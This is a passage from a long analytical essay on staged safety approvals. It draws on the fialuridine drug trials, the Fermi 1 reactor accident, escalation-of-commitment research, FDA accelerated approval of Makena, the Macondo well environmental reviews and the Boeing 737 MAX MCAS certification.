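If a harm does not appear among n people in a trial, the *rule of three* puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its rate at about 3/n. With 1,500 people the limit is 0.2 per cent, so the trials could miss a harm that affects one person in 600. If a million people then took the drug, it would injure about 1,700 of them. For harm that takes a year to appear, only the 100 people who took the drug for a year count, and the limit rises to 3 per cent.

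The n in the formula is the number of people whom doctors have watched long enough for the harm to appear. If a drug damages the liver only after two years of treatment, and nobody has yet taken it for two years, n is zero and the trials set no limit on the risk, however many people took part. The rule also assumes that doctors recognise the harm when they see it, which is difficult if the patients' disease causes the same symptoms.

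### The fialuridine trials

Both problems arose in 1993, when five of the 15 patients in a trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, died. The fullest account is the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), written by a committee of outside experts at the government's request. Fialuridine resembles a building block of DNA and stops a virus from copying itself. The first of the four main trials used a closely related drug, which the body turns into fialuridine.

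| Start of trial | Patients | Planned treatment | Deaths during or after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | 12 with AIDS | 4 weeks | 4 |
| October 1990 | 43 with HIV, of whom 30 also had hepatitis B | 2 weeks; four patients had a second course | 4 |
| April 1992 | 24 with hepatitis B | 4 weeks | 1 |
| March 1993 | 15 with hepatitis B, of whom 11 had been in the 1992 trial | 24 weeks | 5 |

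Investigators kept the 1989 and 1992 trials to four weeks because they had too little animal data to support longer treatment. The drug seemed to work very well. In the 1992 trial, the amount of virus fell by 70 to 95 per cent in the three groups on the highest doses, and side effects during treatment were mild. But the virus came back in most patients after treatment stopped, so investigators next tried six months.

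The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran the 1993 trial for the drug company Eli Lilly. Researchers had already completed a six-month study in mice, and similar studies in rats, dogs and monkeys were under way. For eight weeks the patients had only mild side effects. After the ninth week they began to feel worse, and by mid-June three had stopped taking the drug. The investigators met the company on 22 June and decided to continue for another week, partly because the virus had become undetectable in six of the ten patients who had started in March and April.

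On 25 June a man who had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier went into shock with a failing liver. The investigators halted the trial the next day, but six more patients became severely ill over the following weeks. The Institute of Medicine records that one of them had no new complaints on 26 June and that his liver was working well, but he died on 16 July. Five of the seven patients died, and two survived after liver transplants.

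All seven were among the ten patients who had taken the drug for more than two months. The other five patients had started in June, and none of them showed signs of poisoning. If all 24 patients in the 1992 trial had stayed well, the rate of harm from four weeks of treatment could still have been up to about 12 per cent, by the rule of three. Nobody in the earlier trials had taken fialuridine for two months, so those trials could not limit the estimated rate of harm from treatment that long, which turned out to be seven in ten.

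The investigators had also enrolled those ten patients within a month. In the 1992 trial they had staggered enrolment so that they could see how patients fared on each dose before trying the next. Most of the 1993 patients had taken the drug before and were ready to start, so they enrolled without the usual delay between patients. When the first patient collapsed, the others had been taking the drug for about as long as he had, and for six of them it was too late to stop.

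### Nine deaths, each with its own explanation

Nine patients from the first three trials had died before the 1993 trial began, and the investigators knew about eight of these deaths. They attributed none of them to the drug. Several patients had died of AIDS or related infections. Others had liver failure, which hepatitis B can cause, or pancreatitis, a known side effect of the HIV drug ddI. Of the four patients who had a second course of fialuridine in the 1990 trial, three died within six months of their last dose and the fourth was hospitalized with pancreatitis. But all four were already very ill, and each had taken ddI or had advanced liver disease.

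The usual warning of liver damage, a rise in certain enzymes that injured liver cells release into the blood, was also hard to interpret. In people with hepatitis B, these enzymes often rise temporarily when the body is clearing the virus, so the investigators took higher readings as a sign that the drug was working. After a long discussion with the company and the FDA, they left enzyme levels out of the rules for reducing the dose in 1993 because they did not want to stop a treatment that was succeeding.

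The hardest case was a 59-year-old man who died in January 1993, four months after finishing the 1992 trial. A liver sample taken two months after his treatment showed little change, but the autopsy found a lot of fat in the liver cells. In between, he had an operation under anaesthetic, which seemed a likelier cause than fialuridine. The investigators were uneasy enough to tell patients in the next trial that the drug might have killed him, although the consent form did not list death as a risk. Because they remembered his case, they recognised the drug's effects quickly in June 1993.

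An FDA task force reviewed the first three trials and reported in November 1993. It attributed to the drug any liver or pancreas problem that occurred within six months of treatment, and found ten such events among 79 patients. Enzyme levels had more than tripled in 24 of the patients. According to the Institute of Medicine, the task force observed that the investigators had apparently considered each event separately, and that the rules did not require the company to analyse the events together.

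The Institute's committee thought this worst-case method was misleading. Many drugs for serious diseases would look dangerous if a regulator blamed them for everything that went wrong in the next six months. Enzyme levels were also a poor guide to this drug's toxicity, because they rose very little in the patients who died. Of the ten events, the committee accepted only the 59-year-old's death as clearly caused by the drug, though it could not rule the drug out in some of the others. It concluded that nobody had information that should have led them to prevent the disaster. An NIH panel had already reached much the same view, calling the deaths "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994).

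Public Citizen, a consumer group, strongly disagreed, arguing that the animal studies already pointed to liver damage and that the early trials should have ruled out further trials. But it was working from summaries because the FDA had refused to give it the raw data. Both the task force and the Institute's committee found no warning of liver or pancreas damage in the animal studies.

The task force and the Institute's committee also asked somewhat different questions. The task force asked whether better procedures would have helped, and did not decide whether anyone should have predicted the deaths. The committee asked whether the people involved had acted reasonably on what they knew. It is possible that they did, and that a different procedure would still have given them a better chance.

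### Would pooling the deaths have helped?

To test whether more patients died than expected, the Institute of Medicine committee had to assume how many would have died without the drug, because none of the trials had a control group. It counted four deaths within 26 weeks of joining a trial, against an expected 1.7 to 4.3, depending on the assumed death rate. Even the largest of these differences could easily be due to chance. But this count leaves out the three patients who died after a second course, because they died more than 26 weeks after joining. Over a longer period the three trials had nine deaths, which was still not clearly more than expected.

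The statisticians also checked whether patients on higher doses were more likely to die. With all nine deaths included, the p-value was 0.013, which means that if the dose made no difference, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about 1.3 per cent of the time. The committee advised caution because a patient's dose can depend on other things that affect survival. The investigators also could not have run exactly this analysis before the trial, because they did not hear of one of the deaths until July 1993. Even so, it is the best evidence that someone who looked at all the trials together might have noticed a problem.

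Some useful evidence already existed but arrived too late. In March and April 1993, Eli Lilly gave a few small doses to healthy men and froze their blood samples while it perfected a more sensitive test. Earlier measurements had suggested that the body cleared half the drug in one to four hours. The new test, ready in June, showed that the last of the drug took 28 to 30 hours to fall by half, so it could build up in the body more than the investigators had thought. Two of the men also had raised liver enzymes after only 10 milligrams. Neither had hepatitis B, so the rise could not have come from their bodies clearing the virus. The committee thought none of this would have justified halting a trial that seemed to be succeeding.

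That may be right, but instead of abandoning the drug, the investigators could have started with a few patients and waited before treating the rest. They had good reason to, given the combination of an unexplained death, bad outcomes in all four patients who had taken the drug twice, and a plan to treat people for six times as long as in the previous trial. If three people had begun in March and the rest had waited until July, the same rate of harm would have made about two people severely ill instead of seven. The committee came close to saying this when it recommended that investigators planning longer trials consider whether they know enough to enrol a substantial group at once.

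### Reports that cover every trial

Both reviews recommended that companies combine the results of all their trials, though the Institute's committee did not want companies to presume that the drug had caused every event. The task force's advice led to rule changes proposed in FDA's *Adverse Experience Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* (1994), but the main rules now in use came much later.

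Under ICH's guideline E2F, agreed in 2010, a company writes a Development Safety Update Report every year. This single report covers all the trials of a drug and gives a running total of serious adverse events. The company must also assess whether its view of the drug's risks has changed. The FDA accepts this report in place of the annual report it otherwise requires.

A separate American rule from the same year covers events that sick patients often suffer anyway, such as liver failure in people with hepatitis. A single case proves little, so the company has to analyse such events as a group. If it concludes that they are more frequent among people taking the drug than in a control group, it must tell the FDA within 15 days. The control group may come from the same trial or from older records. The rule does not require companies to assume the worst, so on this point the FDA ended up closer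 to the Institute's view than to its own task force's.

Had these rules applied in 1993, someone would have had to review the ten events together. That review might not have changed the decision. None of the trials had a control group, and the committee's comparison with assumed death rates had shown little. Pooling the trials also could not have shown what six months on the drug would do, because each of the 79 people had taken it for only a few weeks.

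### The part that came loose at Fermi 1

Fermi 1, the reactor on Lake Erie, had an accident that its first assessors could hardly have predicted in detail. The Supreme Court's 1961 ruling had allowed the company to go on building the plant. On 5 October 1966 the operators were slowly raising the reactor's power when radiation alarms went off. They shut it down and later found that fuel had melted in two of the fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that make up the core. Nearly 40 per cent of one assembly and about 25 per cent of the other had melted, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*.

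A piece of zirconium had broken off below the core and blocked about 97 per cent of the flow of liquid sodium to those two assemblies. Accounts differ on whether one piece came loose or two. The zirconium was meant to shield a cone-shaped structure from the heat if the core melted, and the cone was meant to spread out the falling fuel so that it was less likely to restart a nuclear reaction, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. Engineers later decided that the accident the zirconium was there for, a complete loss of coolant flow, was impossible, and they restarted the reactor without replacing the missing zirconium.

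The zirconium was installed in 1959, three years after the Atomic Energy Commission issued the construction permit (Touran 2022), so even a very thorough assessment of the whole project in 1956 would not have covered it. But the Commission already knew in 1956 that the core might melt, and was waiting for experiments on how that would happen.

This only partly supports waiting. The zirconium was in place years before the plant ran, so the review before operation was a chance to check whether it could come loose. The reviewers had far better information than was available in 1956, but their review still did not prevent the accident. The case supports the earlier suggestion about Mülheim-Kärlich that an authority should repeat its overall judgement when a design change matters to safety. It should do so even if the change is meant to make the plant safer, since people may be less inclined to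 look for danger in a safety device.

### What an early assessment can cover

People can often name a type of harm long before they can say how likely it is. A drug company knows at the start that its drug might cause cancer, and the Commission knew that a reactor core might melt. In such cases, an authority gains little by demanding a precise probability at the first gate. It can instead ask the applicant to list the known dangers, the test that will measure each one, and the gate by which the results are due.

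The size of the worst outcome may also be easier to estimate than its probability. An inspector can work out roughly how far chlorine would spread if every tank burst, using only the tonnage and the site plan. The Commission's 1957 estimate of deaths up to 15 miles from a damaged reactor was this kind of calculation. If the worst case would be unacceptable at any realistic probability, the authority can refuse the project without waiting for better evidence.

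Trials also put an upper limit on the probability of harm, but only for harms that appear within the time and at the doses tested. The authority should therefore ask how many people have already had the exposure that the next stage involves. Before the 1993 trial, no one had received the exposure it involved.

Nobody could have listed fialuridine's delayed poisoning as a risk beforehand. The Institute of Medicine called it the first known case of a drug that makes several organs fail long after patients stop taking it. Neither an early assessment of the whole programme nor a careful reading of the standard animal studies would have revealed it. But the investigators could know in advance that they were about to treat people for much longer than anyone had before, and they could have kept the increase small. Engineers similarly raise a new reactor's power gradually. The accident at Fermi 1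 happened at well below full power, when there was less heat to remove from the blocked fuel.

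## Whether a later gate can still refuse

Officials at a later gate have better evidence than anyone had at the start, but it helps only if they can still act on it. Justice Douglas feared in 1961 that the money already spent on a reactor would make it hard for them to do so. Psychologists have since tested a related claim about investors, and regulators have refused or withdrawn approval for enough reactors and medicines to allow a rough check of his fear.

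### Experiments on money already spent

Some people in the nuclear industry counted on the effect Douglas feared. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes an executive who said the trick was to start building more plants without being noticed. By the time opponents challenged the licence, the companies would have built so much that "no one in their right mind will stop us".

Arkes and Blumer call this the *sunk cost effect*, a greater tendency to continue with something after investing money, effort or time in it. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had completed 90 per cent of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 per cent of the money. Another 60 students were asked whether they would start such a project with the airline's last $1 million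 of research money, and only ten said yes.

These answers may be less irrational than they look. The second group might have expected a $1 million plane to be poor, so the researchers repeated the question with a $10 million plane, and again ten out of 60 said yes. But these students had to pay about ten times as much as the first group to get their plane. Someone who thought the finished plane was worth $3 million could sensibly complete it for $1 million and refuse to build it for $10 million.

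In a cleaner test, a university theatre's ticket office gave a discount to randomly chosen buyers of season tickets. People who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets for the first five plays, compared with about 3.3 for those with a discount. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. An effect that fades within months may not explain much about a plant that took ten years to build, although a company building a reactor keeps spending until construction ends.

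In the best-known experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a company's finance chief. Some chose which of two product lines would receive $10 million for development, while others read that someone else had already chosen. They all then saw how the two lines had performed over the next five years and decided how to spend another $20 million. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that line about $13 million on average, compared with averages of around $9 million in the other groups. Staw called this *escalation of commitment*.

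Other researchers have repeated it with mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers. Participants put more money into the line that was doing well, and who had chosen that line made no detectable difference. The study was about 50 per cent larger than Staw's, but it did not ask participants who made the first choice to justify it briefly, as Staw had. An official who has published reasons for an approval is more like Staw's students than like the Polish participants.

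Singer and Singer (1986) found no escalation even among people responsible for a choice that turned out badly. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support for Staw. Meta-analysis of the published experiments still supports a link between responsibility and further investment, but it may overstate the link if researchers more readily publish experiments that find one. The effect is probably real in some conditions, but smaller and less reliable than Staw's result suggests.

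If the effect is real, it seems to work through how people judge evidence. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports four experiments in which people responsible for a failing investment looked for information as evenly as anyone else, but rated the information in favour of reinvesting more highly. Those higher ratings explained part of their extra spending. If officials do the same, sending them more test results will not be enough to correct a mistaken approval.

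All these participants were deciding whether to spend more of a company's money. A safety authority hasn't spent anything, but it may want to protect its reputation for having approved the right project. The experiments make Douglas's worry plausible, but they can't show how often regulators give in.

### Reactors that were finished, or nearly

In January 1984 a licensing board of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) denied an operating licence to Commonwealth Edison's plant at Byron, Illinois, where a reactor was almost complete. It was the first outright denial by such a board. The board lacked confidence in the quality checks on the contractors' work, especially the electrical work. It had not found that the plant was dangerous, but the company had to prove that the plant was sound.

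The refusal lasted about nine months. In May an appeal board within the NRC sent the case back for more evidence on a programme to reinspect the work. After further hearings the licensing board was satisfied, and in October it authorised the licence. The board had asked for better evidence and the company had supplied it, which is how a gate should work, though someone who agrees with Douglas could say that the money already spent decided the outcome. Byron shows that a safety body can make the owner of a nearly finished reactor wait, but it doesn't show that the board would have kept refusing if the reinspection had gone badly.

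Doubts about workmanship ended a nuclear project at the Zimmer plant in Ohio. The NRC stopped safety-related construction there in November 1982, when the reactor was about 97 per cent complete. In January 1984 the owners decided to convert the plant to coal, because checking and repairing the work would have cost too much. The NRC never had to refuse the operating licence, so a count of formal refusals would miss some of its influence.

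Other countries, and other parts of government, have stopped reactors that were already finished. Austria built one at Zwentendorf on the Danube for more than 5 billion schillings. On 5 November 1978 voters rejected it by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and parliament then banned nuclear power stations. No safety authority had rejected the plant. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported it and had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor.

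The fast breeder at Kalkar in West Germany cost about DM 7 billion and was ready by the mid-1980s. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia had granted a series of partial permits, but it withheld the operating permit and cited safety, especially after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Its governing party had also turned against breeders, so it is hard to separate the safety judgement from the politics. The federal government, which wanted the plant to run, instructed the state on how to conduct the review, and in 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state had to follow those instructions. The federal research ministry still ended the project in March 1991, largely because of the delay. The plant was expensive to maintain, and its backers were unwilling to go on paying.

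The Shoreham nuclear plant, on Long Island near New York, is the most difficult case for anyone who trusts the safety gate. According to *Vicarious Entrapment*, a psychology paper that uses the plant as an example of escalation, the owner first expected to spend $70 million and eventually spent more than $6 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required better emergency plans. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate people safely, and the county and the state refused to take part in planning.

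The NRC responded in 1987 by changing its rules so that it could license a plant based on the company's own emergency plan if local governments would not cooperate. The purpose was reasonable, since any county could otherwise veto a reactor by refusing to plan, but the change also removed an obstacle for Shoreham and another finished plant that were waiting for licences. The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989, by which time the owner had agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar and never run it commercially. Customers paid much of the cost through their electricity bills. Low-power tests had made the reactor radioactive, which added to the cost of dismantling it.

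The people who might have to evacuate from around the Shoreham nuclear plant already lived on a long, narrow island before construction began. An authority that had examined evacuation at the construction gate could have refused the site before money was spent on building the plant.

These cases refute the strongest form of the momentum argument, that nobody will stop a plant after a company has spent billions on it. Shoreham's owners may well have escalated their commitment, but the state didn't have to do the same. At Mülheim-Kärlich, a court stopped a plant that was already running. The cases are much less reassuring about safety regulators. Voters stopped Zwentendorf, a state government negotiated Shoreham's closure after the NRC had been preparing to license it, and Kalkar ended after a political fight between two levels of government. People also remember these plants because they are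 unusual. Nobody can calculate how often the final gate failed without knowing how many finished reactors deserved refusal.

### Medicines approved before the proof

Medicines provide better numbers because the FDA approves some of them on the understanding that it may later withdraw the approval. It created *accelerated approval* in 1992, partly in response to AIDS. A company can use this route for a drug that treats a serious disease and seems better than existing treatments. The company can get approval before showing that patients live longer or feel better. It can rely instead on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, or on an early clinical result.

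After the FDA grants accelerated approval, the company normally has to prove the drug's benefit in a confirmatory trial. The FDA is also deferring part of the safety judgement, because whether a side effect is acceptable depends on how much good the drug does. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't carry it out diligently. Many companies give up the approval when the FDA asks, but a company that objects has a right to be heard before the FDA withdraws it.

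Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, a study in the medical journal JAMA, followed cancer drugs that took this route. They counted each use of a drug separately and found 129 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2023. For the 46 granted by the end of 2017, more than five years had passed, which is long enough to judge how they turned out:

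| Outcome for the 46 earlier approvals | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |

Ten withdrawals out of 46 is a substantial number, close to the one in five we would expect if provisional judgements were right about 80 per cent of the time. The time from approval to withdrawal also fell over the period, from 9.9 years to 3.6.

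The conversions are more worrying. Confirmatory trials showed an improvement in survival or quality of life for only 20 of the 46, so the FDA must have converted at least nine without such proof. It based 19 of the 48 conversions in the larger group on longer overall survival and 21 on *progression-free survival*, the time before a cancer grows or the patient dies. It based seven on how many tumours shrank, usually together with how long the shrinkage lasted, and made one even though the confirmatory trial had failed. Progression-free survival can be a reasonable measure for some cancers, particularly those that patients live with for many years. But a company that gains early approval on one surrogate and regular approval on another may never have to show that its drug helps anyone live longer or better.

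### Twelve years of Makena

In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a weekly injection of a synthetic hormone for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In a trial of 463 women, 37 per cent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55 per cent of those on a placebo. The FDA took the lower rate as a likely sign of healthier babies and required a larger trial to confirm it.

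That trial had started in 2009, but American doctors already used the hormone widely, and few women wanted to risk getting a placebo. Only about a quarter of the 1,708 participants came from the United States, and most of the rest came from Russia and Ukraine. The 2019 results showed that 11.0 per cent of women given the drug and 11.5 per cent of those given the placebo gave birth before 35 weeks. The babies of women given the drug were no healthier than the others.

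An advisory committee voted only nine to seven that October in favour of withdrawing the drug. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing, held in October 2022. The company argued that the women in the second trial had been at lower risk than typical American patients, and wanted to keep selling the drug while it gathered more evidence. This time the committee voted 14 to one against allowing this. In March 2023 the company offered to withdraw Makena gradually, but the FDA ended the approval with immediate effect on 6 April.

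Makena stayed on sale for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed. The withdrawal procedure seems a more likely cause of the delay than the psychology of escalation, since the centre that had approved the drug also proposed withdrawing it. The company could keep selling Makena until the FDA completed every step, so it gained from each delay. Doctors and patients had also come to rely on the drug, which treated a frightening condition that had no other approved drug. And the first approval had made Makena easy to obtain, which made it harder to recruit Americans for the confirmatory trial and later gave the company an argument against the result.

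### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the procedure in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. By the date of approval, the FDA must specify the conditions for the trial, which can include an enrolment target and a completion date. The company must report progress about every six months. For a contested withdrawal, the Act replaced the long formal hearing with a written explanation, a chance to meet the Commissioner or a delegate, a written appeal and public comment. The FDA must also consult an advisory committee if the company asks and no committee has yet considered the issue.

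The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, and took about seven months from its notice in July 2023 to its decision in February 2024. The same interval for Makena was two and a half years. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the reform sped up the process, because the company had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States.

In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA said it would generally count a trial as under way if the company has started enrolling patients, set a realistic completion date and shown that it can finish on time after approval. The last condition matters because Makena's trial was under way before approval and still took another eight years to produce a result. A stricter rule would require the company to finish most of the enrolment before approval, but for a rare disease that could keep a useful drug from patients for years.

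### What makes a refusal credible

Makena suggests that refusal is easiest before anyone uses the product. After approval, the authority has to take something away from people who may believe it works, and it may have lost the chance to run a clean test. The bleach plant could likewise finish the important checks before the tanks are full and the town's waterworks relies on the bleach. Trials before approval show that drugs can be checked this way, but waiting for the results isn't always humane. A patient with an untreatable cancer may reasonably accept a drug that has only been shown to shrink tumours.

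It also helps if the applicant keeps the burden of proof and faces consequences for not meeting it. At Byron, the company could not run its reactor while the board waited for evidence, whereas Makena's company could sell its drug while the FDA assembled the case for withdrawal. An approval that expires would put the burden back on the company, and the European Union already limits its conditional approvals of medicines to one year at a time. An expiry date is a weak check, though, if the approval continues during a dispute over renewal. Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, kept its European approval until March 2025, although the regulator's scientific committee had first advised against renewal in September 2023.

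Setting the criteria beforehand would address the bias that Schultze and colleagues found, because officials would have less room to decide afterwards which evidence mattered. For example, the authority could state at the build gate that it will refuse operation if more than two of 500 sampled welds fail inspection. Officials could still change a limit, as the NRC did with emergency planning at Shoreham, and new evidence sometimes justifies a change. But they would have to make the change openly and explain why.

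The evidence is more mixed on whether the later stage should be decided by someone who did not approve the earlier one. This is the obvious remedy if Staw is right, and Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) found conditional support for it in a working organisation. But *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that people could escalate without being responsible for the original decision. Białek and colleagues describe earlier work in which people treated someone else's investment almost as their own, for instance by eating more of a bland cake because another person had put time and money into it. A 2022 study of whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation also had mixed results, according to *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications. Another common suggestion is to hold officials accountable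 for how they decide, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt to replicate the evidence for it.

A new decider has less reason to defend the earlier approval, which probably still helps where that approval was controversial. But the new officials may not know which questions their predecessors left open. The fialuridine investigators recognised the poisoning quickly because they remembered a man who had died five months earlier. An authority that changes its staff between gates needs to tell the new officials about its remaining doubts as well as what it approved.

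## How risk goes uncounted between separate approvals

Officials at a later stage may be able and willing to refuse approval, yet still allow a danger because they think someone else has already assessed it. This is why nobody assessed the chlorine trains in the bleach example. The same thing has happened with an oil well, an airliner and an artificial hip.

### The Macondo well

On 20 April 2010 an exploratory well called Macondo blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, under almost 5,000 feet of water. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded and sank, and eleven of its crew died. Graham and Reilly (2011), who led the national commission on the disaster, testified to Congress that the crew had been completing the well.

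The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a federal agency, had approved the drilling in stages. It adopted a five-year national programme of lease sales, planned a group of sales in the Gulf and held the one that included BP's block. It then approved BP's exploration plan and issued permits to drill. The National Environmental Policy Act applied at every stage, but *tiering* let later reviews refer to a broad early statement instead of repeating it.

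The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees these reviews, traced the whole series in its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010).

| Date | Document | Treatment of a large spill |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Assessment of deepwater drilling | Up to 120 days to stop a blowout; more research recommended |
| April 2007 | Statement on the national programme | General effects of oil; "minimal" harm expected from deepwater spills |
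| April 2007 | Statement on the group of Gulf sales | Spills of over 1,000 and over 10,000 barrels; "minimal" harm expected from deepwater spills |
| October 2007 | Assessment of the sale that included BP's block | No new significant effects |
| March and April 2009 | Reviews of BP's exploration plan | No analysis of spills or blowouts |
| May 2009 to April 2010 | Four drilling permits | Exempt from further review |

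The MMS reviewers expected little harm because they thought the oil would break down before it reached the shore. They relied partly on the record of spills in American waters since 1964. Ixtoc I, a Mexican well in the Gulf, had leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months, starting in 1979. The reviewers mentioned this spill when they discussed sea turtles and birds, but left it out of their probabilities because it had happened outside American waters.

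BP's exploration plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day and claimed that the company could handle 300,000. One MMS office compared these two figures while the environmental reviewers were finishing their own work, but the figures never appeared in the environmental reviews. The actual flow was about 60,000 barrels a day, according to an estimate in Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore NEPA review*. At that rate the well passed 10,000 barrels in about four hours. (In one footnote, the Council gives the agency's spill sizes as barrels per day, but even then the real flow was six times the larger figure.)

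BP's figure was therefore for a spill bigger than the real one, but it was used only to check whether BP claimed to have enough clean-up equipment. Nobody at MMS used it to assess what such a spill would do to the Gulf. The reviewers of the exploration plan left spills out because the agency had analysed them at the lease-sale stage. Legal Planet's *Heads in Sand, Oil in Water* (2010) argues that the agency used this minimal, optimistic analysis to justify doing none for the site itself. The Council did not judge whether any of the reviews was adequate, but it found that the procedure for exempting a plan was not designed to carry forward earlier reviews' findings about spills.

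The exemptions dated from 1981 and 1986. By the end of 1986 companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water, and by 2010 the total was 3,754. The exemption for exploration plans did not cover "relatively untested deepwater" or unusual technology, so MMS could have decided that Macondo needed a fuller review. But MMS had only 30 days by law to decide on an exploration plan. BP applied for the last drilling permit on 15 April 2010, five days before the explosion, and MMS approved it the same day.

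Some of the risk was first deferred and later went uncounted, though no single decision caused the change. In 2000, MMS staff recommended research on the effects of a deepwater blowout and proposed studying ways to prevent and contain a spill. The agency decided that none of the research was important enough to hold up drilling. Researchers later published several relevant studies, but MMS did not cite them in the main 2007 reviews. The proposed safeguards were also missing from the later documents.

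In *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout*, Houck (2011) points out that three separate federal laws already required someone to consider the worst case. A thorough environmental review might not have prevented the blowout, since it would not normally cover how a crew seals a well, but it might have shortened the spill. In 2000 MMS was considering a rule requiring operators to guarantee access to a rig that could drill a relief well. A reviewer who took a blowout of 60,000 barrels a day seriously would have had good reason to ask for that access.

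After the spill, the government required companies to include a blowout scenario in each exploration plan. The agency that replaced MMS also expected to write an environmental assessment of every deepwater plan for the foreseeable future.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A thorough assessment can also become useless if somebody changes the design afterwards. In March 2017 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a new version of a plane it had first certified in 1967. The size and position of the new engines affected how the plane handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to keep the MAX feeling like earlier 737s (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring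 the nose down.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and another crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Investigators suspected a single faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how the agency had approved the 737 MAX's flight controls. The panel reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During test flights, the company found that the plane behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover that too. The review's chairman said MCAS had changed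 from a "relatively benign system" to a "much more aggressive" one.

Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which had settings only for high speed. Boeing added low-speed settings in Revision D, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. The review team found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that low speed needed no new analysis because high speed was the critical case. It also didn't update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment, which were among the documents meant to inform the FAA.

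Boeing left another analysis unchanged for a similar reason. Its engineers had studied the worst combined failure of the plane's two sensors, in which one fails completely and the other gives false readings. They had already classed this as catastrophic, so they did not revise the analysis when they added MCAS. But MCAS made a much likelier fault, false readings from one sensor, more dangerous. Analyzing only the worst case is therefore not enough if a later change could make another case much worse.

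Boeing relied on the pilots to correct any mistake MCAS made, and assumed they would respond within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time the stabiliser would have moved only about 1.1 degrees. The review team found no studies to support the official guidance behind the four-second figure, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer to respond, even to problems they were expecting. Boeing also concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the plane each time.

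Boeing's calculation was also generous. A false activation of MCAS counted as a hazardous failure, which must happen less than once in ten million flying hours. Boeing's assessment multiplied the chance of the failure by one in a thousand, the assumed chance that the plane would be outside its usual range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time. With that adjustment, the system would meet the target even if it failed once in 10,000 hours. The review team thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests. It also seems unsuitable for a fault that could activate MCAS soon after an ordinary takeoff.

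The rules for approving a changed aircraft encouraged this piecemeal approach. They required Boeing to assess each change and the areas it affected. The sensor was the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not affect it, so it fell outside the review, even though it affected MCAS. The team recommended that reviewers also look at the areas "affecting a change".

The team thought the process worked well for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how systems and pilots interact. It recommended that regulators presume a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. It also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the existing rules when they decided that the MAX did not need a new certificate.

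Nobody at the FAA seems to have fully understood MCAS. Boeing had spread its description over several documents, and different groups of officials knew about different parts. The agency at first kept responsibility for checking the relevant safety documents, then delegated it to a unit of Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual during certification, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of it. The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

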